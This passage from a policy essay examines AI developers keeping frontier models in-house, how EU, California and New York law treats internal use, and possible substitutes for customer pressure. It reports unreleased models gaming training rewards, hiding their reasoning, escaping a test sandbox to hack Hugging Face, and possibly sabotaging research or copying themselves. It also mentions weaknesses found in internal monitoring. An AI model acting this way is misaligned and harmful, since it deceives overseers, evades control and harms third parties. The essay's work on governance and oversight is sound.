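Customers also press developers over less dramatic matters, such as data retention. A developer may keep copies of the requests a company sends to its model for some time, for instance to check for misuse. A bank or law firm may be unable to accept this if the requests contain a client's secrets. Anthropic's prospectus discusses problems with data retention for Fable, and Mowshowitz, in thezvi, lists them among the reasons the company grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026.

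A customer in this position can easily keep using an older Claude model or switch to a competitor whose terms it can accept, without having to organise anyone else. If enough customers do so, the developer sees the effect in its sales. Exit works best for this kind of complaint because it concerns the customer's own data and competitors may offer something better.

But the evidence that it worked here is weak. Mowshowitz also blames unpopular models and a strong competitor, and total revenue doesn't show how much of the effect came from the data terms. The prospectus shows that Anthropic thought the matter worth mentioning to investors, but not that it changed the terms because customers had left.

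### The cases side by side

| Case | Who lost access or went without | What they could do | What they did | Whether the decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Everyone outside the programme | Apply, wait or use another model | Some applied or accepted invitations | Anthropic widened access, as it had planned |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Nearly all Google's customers, for 13 days | Use a comparable model | Mostly had no time to do much | Google widened access, as it had planned |
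| Limits on AI research, 2026 | Companies that develop AI | Use another model for research | Little is public | No known change |
| Windsurf, June 2025 | A deployer and its users | Find other routes to Claude or other models | Both | Yes, after a new owner took over |
| Cursor, August 2026 | A deployer, which got no new OpenAI models for three months | Negotiate, or rely on other models and users' own accounts | Its owner negotiated | Yes, under a new agreement |
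| Federal order, February 2026 | Federal agencies, by their own government's decision | Buy from competitors | The government also designated Anthropic a risk | Anthropic kept its restrictions |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | All customers | Use other models or lobby | Customers and investors protested | The government relented after Anthropic worked with it |
| Fable's data terms, 2026 | Customers who couldn't accept them | Use another model | Some probably left or stayed away | Unknown |

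SpaceX is the only customer in the table that may have persuaded a developer to abandon a decision through bargaining. But it is also very rich, competes with OpenAI and might supply computing power, so its case is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do.

The cases are a poor sample because all of them were newsworthy. A small company that loses access and shuts down rarely makes the news, so the cases make customers look stronger than they are. A large bank that privately negotiates better terms doesn't make the news either, and that omission has the opposite effect. There's no good way to tell which omission is larger.

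Nearly everyone affected could buy a comparable model from someone else. That limited the harm to customers and gave developers a reason to restore access before too many customers left. The closest to an exception was in June 2026, when the government restrained Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time. Even then, customers could use Google's models, older Anthropic and OpenAI models, or Chinese open-weight models. None of these cases shows what would happen if every leading developer kept its newest model in-house.

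### The debate over keeping future models in-house

That possibility became less theoretical on November 24, 2026, when Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful models they had built. The report cites more than two dozen unnamed sources. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees, so even if all the sources worked there, they would be about half a percent of its staff. They are enough to establish that there was a debate, but not how many people took each side.

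The sources said some unreleased models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The models found ways to earn rewards in training without doing what their developers wanted, and some hid or misrepresented their reasoning. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted to stop training new models. Internal-only use was a middle course, since the companies would keep building and using the models but stop releasing them.

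If the sources are right about the danger, this is an odd compromise. A model that deceives the people who test it can also deceive the people who work with it, and it may have access to the company's code and computers. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Withholding the unreleased model from customers did not protect Hugging Face from the attack.

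Anthropic made much the same point in its reply. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In their replies, neither company ruled out keeping future models in-house, and slower releases would not limit OpenAI's internal use.

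Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* also reports that one option under discussion is to sell products without giving customers access to the model behind them. A chemist, for example, could submit a problem and get an answer, but couldn't use the model for anything the developer hadn't planned. This would make misuse harder and bring in some money. It would also prevent a repeat of the Cursor dispute, because a company like Cursor would have no access to lose.

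Some employees feared that executives would put profits before safety. Customers usually want the strongest model early, which gives the company a financial reason to release it. An employee who wants more caution may therefore welcome less dependence on customers, provided the company doesn't use that freedom to develop models faster in private.

Within a day, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to put off action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Anthropic's shares also fell below their offer price for the first time in premarket trading that morning. The timing doesn't prove that the report caused the drop, and investors who sold may have worried about lost sales, danger or something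 else.

On 30 November Anthropic announced its pause in general releases of new advanced models, but it described this as a delay and kept selling the models it had already released. Two days later OpenAI agreed to offer Astra through Grok Build and to more developers and businesses. Astra was already on the market, so the agreement doesn't show what OpenAI will do with the stronger models its employees were worried about. By early December neither company had said it would keep its future models in-house permanently.

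## Legal texts: which duties depend on release and what could replace the customer check

A developer that keeps a model in-house gives up the income from selling it but also avoids some legal duties. Product-safety law usually applies once a company offers something for sale, and much new AI law works the same way. A few words in a law can determine whether it covers a model that only its developer uses.

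### The EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A system is a model plus whatever lets it do things, such as a user interface or permission to run code. The Act covers a system once a company places it on the market or puts it into service, but it covers a general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, only once a company places it on the market.

"Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", which seems to cover a system that a developer gives its own staff. "Placing on the market" sounds more like selling. Pistillo considers whether the second term could also cover use inside the developer's own business, but doubts it because the two terms would then mean almost the same thing.

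A better argument comes from Recital 97, one of the introductory passages that help courts interpret the Act. Under it, if a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A model that does research needs access to code, tools and chips, so in practice it's nearly always part of a system.

The best argument against coverage is also in the same recital, which exempts a developer's own model when the developer uses it for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to providing others with a product or service and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly counts internal use as placing the model on the market if the use is essential to such a product or service or affects the rights of people in the EU.

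The dispute is therefore partly about whether a model that helps build the next model is essential to a product. If Anthropic used Model 2 to generate training data for a model it planned to sell, the case for covering Model 2 would be good. But a company that sells nothing has no product that its research model could be essential to, so a developer that moved towards internal-only use would find the exemption easier to claim.

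A separate exemption covers models and systems built and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads it narrowly, by comparison with the EU's chemicals law. That law defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and it treats research aimed at products separately. On this reading, a small model built to study deception would be exempt, but one built to make training more efficient would not. Pistillo admits that the comparison is imperfect. Scientific research can be very large, as the Large Hadron Collider shows, and a discovery made for science can end up in a product a year later.

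The Act also excludes research and testing before a model is released or put into service. Staff often start using a model while it's still in training, so a developer could argue that the model is still under development.

Whether the Act applies also depends on location. An American developer could keep its best model away from its European staff, but Pistillo thinks the Act could still apply to the system if those staff used its output, such as research results sent from California. The developer could avoid that by leaving its European offices out of the project.

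Kwon and Casper also think the Act covers most internal use, but they rely heavily on an earlier paper by Pistillo, so their agreement adds little independent support. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but its guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Even if the Act covers a withheld model, regulators may learn little about it. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires a detailed report when a developer places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to get mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents. The detailed report must also describe how the company has used the model to develop others, and any AI it plans to use to improve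 the model over the next six months. Regulators can therefore learn something about a company's other models when it releases one.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), to "deploy" a model means to make it available "to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition covers selling a model to a single bank but excludes giving it to outsiders mainly for testing.

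A developer that deploys a new frontier model must publish a report on it. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk in that report. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A developer does not have to publish this report for a model that never leaves the company.

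Other duties apply whether or not the developer releases the model. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, including risk from "internal use". It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

The public can't see these summaries because the law exempts them from public-records requests. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists a subsection on "Internal use assessment publication" in its outline of the August 2025 version of the bill. If that label is accurate, the bill changed from publication to confidential reporting within about a month.

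A developer counts as large only if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so most of California's rules on internal use depend on sales. If a developer ended all sales on 1 January 2027, its 2026 revenue would keep it under these rules through 2027. They would no longer apply from 2028, unless it had an affiliate with enough revenue, as Google DeepMind does. A developer that withheld its best model but kept selling older ones would remain covered.

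Developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, including incidents with internal models. Theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so China's theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027* wouldn't count by itself. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

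The state's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties, as the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* explains. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is what Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kwon and Casper found its wording on deployment and internal use nearly identical to that of California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires large ones to register with the state, but it lacks California's whistleblower protections. It covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". A developer that trained and ran a model in Texas and never sold it might fall outside the law, but it would be covered if it sold the model to a New York bank.

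| Law | Terms that matter | Is a model that nobody sells covered? | How sales affect coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Placing on the market", "putting into service" | Probably, if staff in the EU use it and it helps make a product | A developer without products can more easily claim an exemption |
| California SB 53 | "Deploy", "internal use" | Yes, but there is no public report on it | Most duties require revenue above $500 million |
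| New York RAISE Act | "Deploy", "internal use" | Yes, if the developer trains or runs it in New York | A sale in New York brings a model under the law |

### Three gaps, and METR's argument about testing

Kwon and Casper identify unclear scope as one gap in these laws. For instance, both state laws require large developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word.

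Another gap is that the laws require checks at intervals, while internal models can change every day. Suppose a developer assesses a model in January, then spends February training it on the company's own code and giving it new tools. By March the model may be far more capable, but the developer may have reported nothing, because each change was small and the developer decides which changes are large enough to report.

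The last gap is that regulators can't find out for themselves which internal models exist or what they can do. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but the department would first have to know which developers to ask. The bill's main sanction is a ban on releasing a model "outside the custody of the developer", which wouldn't deter a company that had no plans to release it.

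METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* raised a similar problem in January 2025. It argues that testing just before release makes sense for cars and toys, because the main danger is to the buyer. A powerful AI model can harm people who never bought it, even before it goes on sale. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals of its own and sabotage research or copy itself to other computers. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of these if the company has already been using the model for months. If nobody plans to release the model, the test may never take place.

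METR still wants developers to test before release. It also wants them to forecast a model's abilities before training it, test for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely, secure its weights and monitor its work. The risk of theft is the hardest to undo, because a developer that finds a problem can stop using a model, but thieves can still steal the weights for as long as the developer keeps them.

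Two events in 2026 support METR's argument. Anthropic did not run its full set of tests on Model 2 because it did not plan to release the model, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while one of them was still unreleased.

### Replacing the information

Customers and other users reveal what a released model can do. A developer could supply some of that information itself. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose disclosures in four categories:

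- **Capabilities** include how internal models differ from public ones, their scores on a few tests, and their share of the computing power the company spends on running models.
- **Usage** covers the tasks the models do and how long they work without human direction.
- **Safety mitigations** cover monitoring and other safeguards, and how hard the company has tried to defeat them.
- **Governance** covers who has access, which uses the company forbids, and what it does when a model behaves badly.

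If developers won't disclose all this, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: the behaviours a company watches for and its planned response, the difference in ability between internal and public models, the safeguards in place, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, and give sensitive details only to regulators or trusted evaluators. The reports would also cover models already on sale if staff used them for important internal work, so a developer couldn't avoid reporting by selling a few copies.

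California could enforce this by specifying what the summaries it already receives must contain. The EU and New York could do the same with their own reports. By December 2026, none of them had a standard list like this one.

The strongest objection is that outsiders can't check the reports. Charnock and colleagues accept this, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because a false statement could later be discovered. That seems too optimistic, since a false statement about a model only its developer can use is unlikely to be discovered unless an employee speaks up. Charnock and colleagues also warn that news of a developer moving chips to internal research could push its competitors to do the same.

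Outside assessments solve part of this problem. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to Pistillo, METR found that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones on average. The gap at any one company could be much longer, and the figure covers only one point in time. Charnock and colleagues describe how a METR researcher, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several weaknesses that Anthropic didn't know about and so couldn't have disclosed.

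Embedded evaluators go further because they work inside the company and can see ordinary use as it happens. The best example so far is the six METR employees to whom Anthropic gave desks and access in October. But METR can't make Anthropic continue the arrangement, and evaluators who could lose their access have a reason to soften their criticism, as do the chosen partners in a limited release.

A law could give embedded evaluators a right to stay. Kwon and Casper point out that America's nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. AI inspectors would need unusual skills, and people with those skills can earn far more at the companies they would be inspecting.

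Unlike outsiders, employees can already see what happens inside a company. California protects employees who report a danger if their job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report. Other staff who use the same models may not qualify.

### Replacing access

Competition law could in principle force a developer to sell. In the United States a company can usually choose its customers. An exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains, who had ended a joint lift ticket with the fourth. In *Trinko* (2004) the Court put that case near the outer limit of the law and stressed that the owner had abandoned a presumably profitable arrangement. A developer that stops selling a model is therefore easier to sue than one that never sold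 it, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against selling at all.

European law demands somewhat more of dominant companies. Under *Bronner* (1998), a competitor generally has to show that it can't do without what the dominant company refuses to supply. In *Android Auto* (2025), the Court of Justice dropped that requirement for a platform its owner had built for others to use as well. An API fits that description much better than a research model built for the developer's own staff.

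Competition authorities and competitors who sue can enforce these rules. As of December 2026, developers had no special duty to sell frontier models, and a claim under the general rules would be hard to win while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sold comparable ones. The slowness of litigation is an even bigger problem. The *Android Auto* dispute began in 2018 and took more than six years to reach that ruling, while OpenBrain in *AI 2027* needs exclusive use of its model for only six months. A court would also be reluctant to order the sale of a model that might help someone build a weapon.

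A legislature could instead require developers to give access to several independent bodies, such as a government testing institute, a group of universities and the maintainers of important software. This would avoid putting a dangerous model on general sale, and no single body could keep the findings to itself. Project Glasswing and Google's Fairwind gave outsiders access in 2026, but the developers chose the participants. The strongest objection is security, since every new user is another person a spy could bribe or hack. Keeping the weights on the developer's machines reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

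Releasing a model before using it for research would give everyone access to it. As of December 2026, no law required this, and Anthropic's 14-day wait before research use doesn't require the company to release anything. A government could impose such a rule, but it would need inspectors to tell whether researchers had started using a model early. The strongest objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release at all.

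### Replacing the money

Investors, lenders and suppliers of computing power could attach conditions to what they provide. Suppose a lender promises a developer $40 billion in four equal parts, and pays each part only if an outside evaluator confirms that the developer has tested every model its staff use. The first time the developer failed to meet the condition, the lender could withhold $10 billion without needing a new law.

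No known public contract works this way. Microsoft's 2025 terms with OpenAI covered internal models, but Microsoft obtained those rights for its own use. Backers profit if secret research succeeds, so most have little reason to pay for tests that slow it down. A developer with as much cash as Anthropic had after its share sale could also refuse the conditions.

Governments could make suppliers help with enforcement. Kwon and Casper suggest that safety duties could begin once a company has used a certain amount of computing power to run a model. Cloud companies already measure how much capacity each tenant uses, although they may not know which model is running. Such a threshold would be hard to game, but it wouldn't track danger closely, because a developer could use a lot of computing power on harmless translation and very little on a dangerous experiment. Google runs its own data centres,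 so someone else would have to check its figures.

### Information without the power to refuse

Someone who only receives a report lacks a customer's power to refuse payment. Suppose a developer tells California, in a summary the public won't see, that its agents rewrite training code without human review. SB 53 doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services stop the practice. Critics can fairly object that such disclosure changes very little.

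Disclosure can create obligations and give more powerful people something to act on. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If the framework says that staff won't use an untested model, using one breaks the law. The developer can weaken its promise, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Legislators, investors and employees can then object. But the developer writes the framework, and this works only if the original promise was meaningful. Confidential summaries are much less effective, because most people who could put pressure on the developer never see them.

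The choice of penalty also matters, because some penalties deter a developer less as it gives up sales. Kwon and Casper list fines in proportion to revenue, a ban on releasing models until the company complies internally, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal models. A fine of 3% of revenue costs a company with $100 billion in revenue $3 billion, but costs one with $10 billion only $300 million. A ban on release, like the export restrictions on Fable 5, does most harm to a developer that wants to sell. Personal liability would deter executives regardless of the company's sales.

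An order to stop using a model internally wouldn't depend on sales either, but neither state law gives a regulator the power to issue one. The European Commission would have to establish that the AI Act covers the model before issuing such an order.
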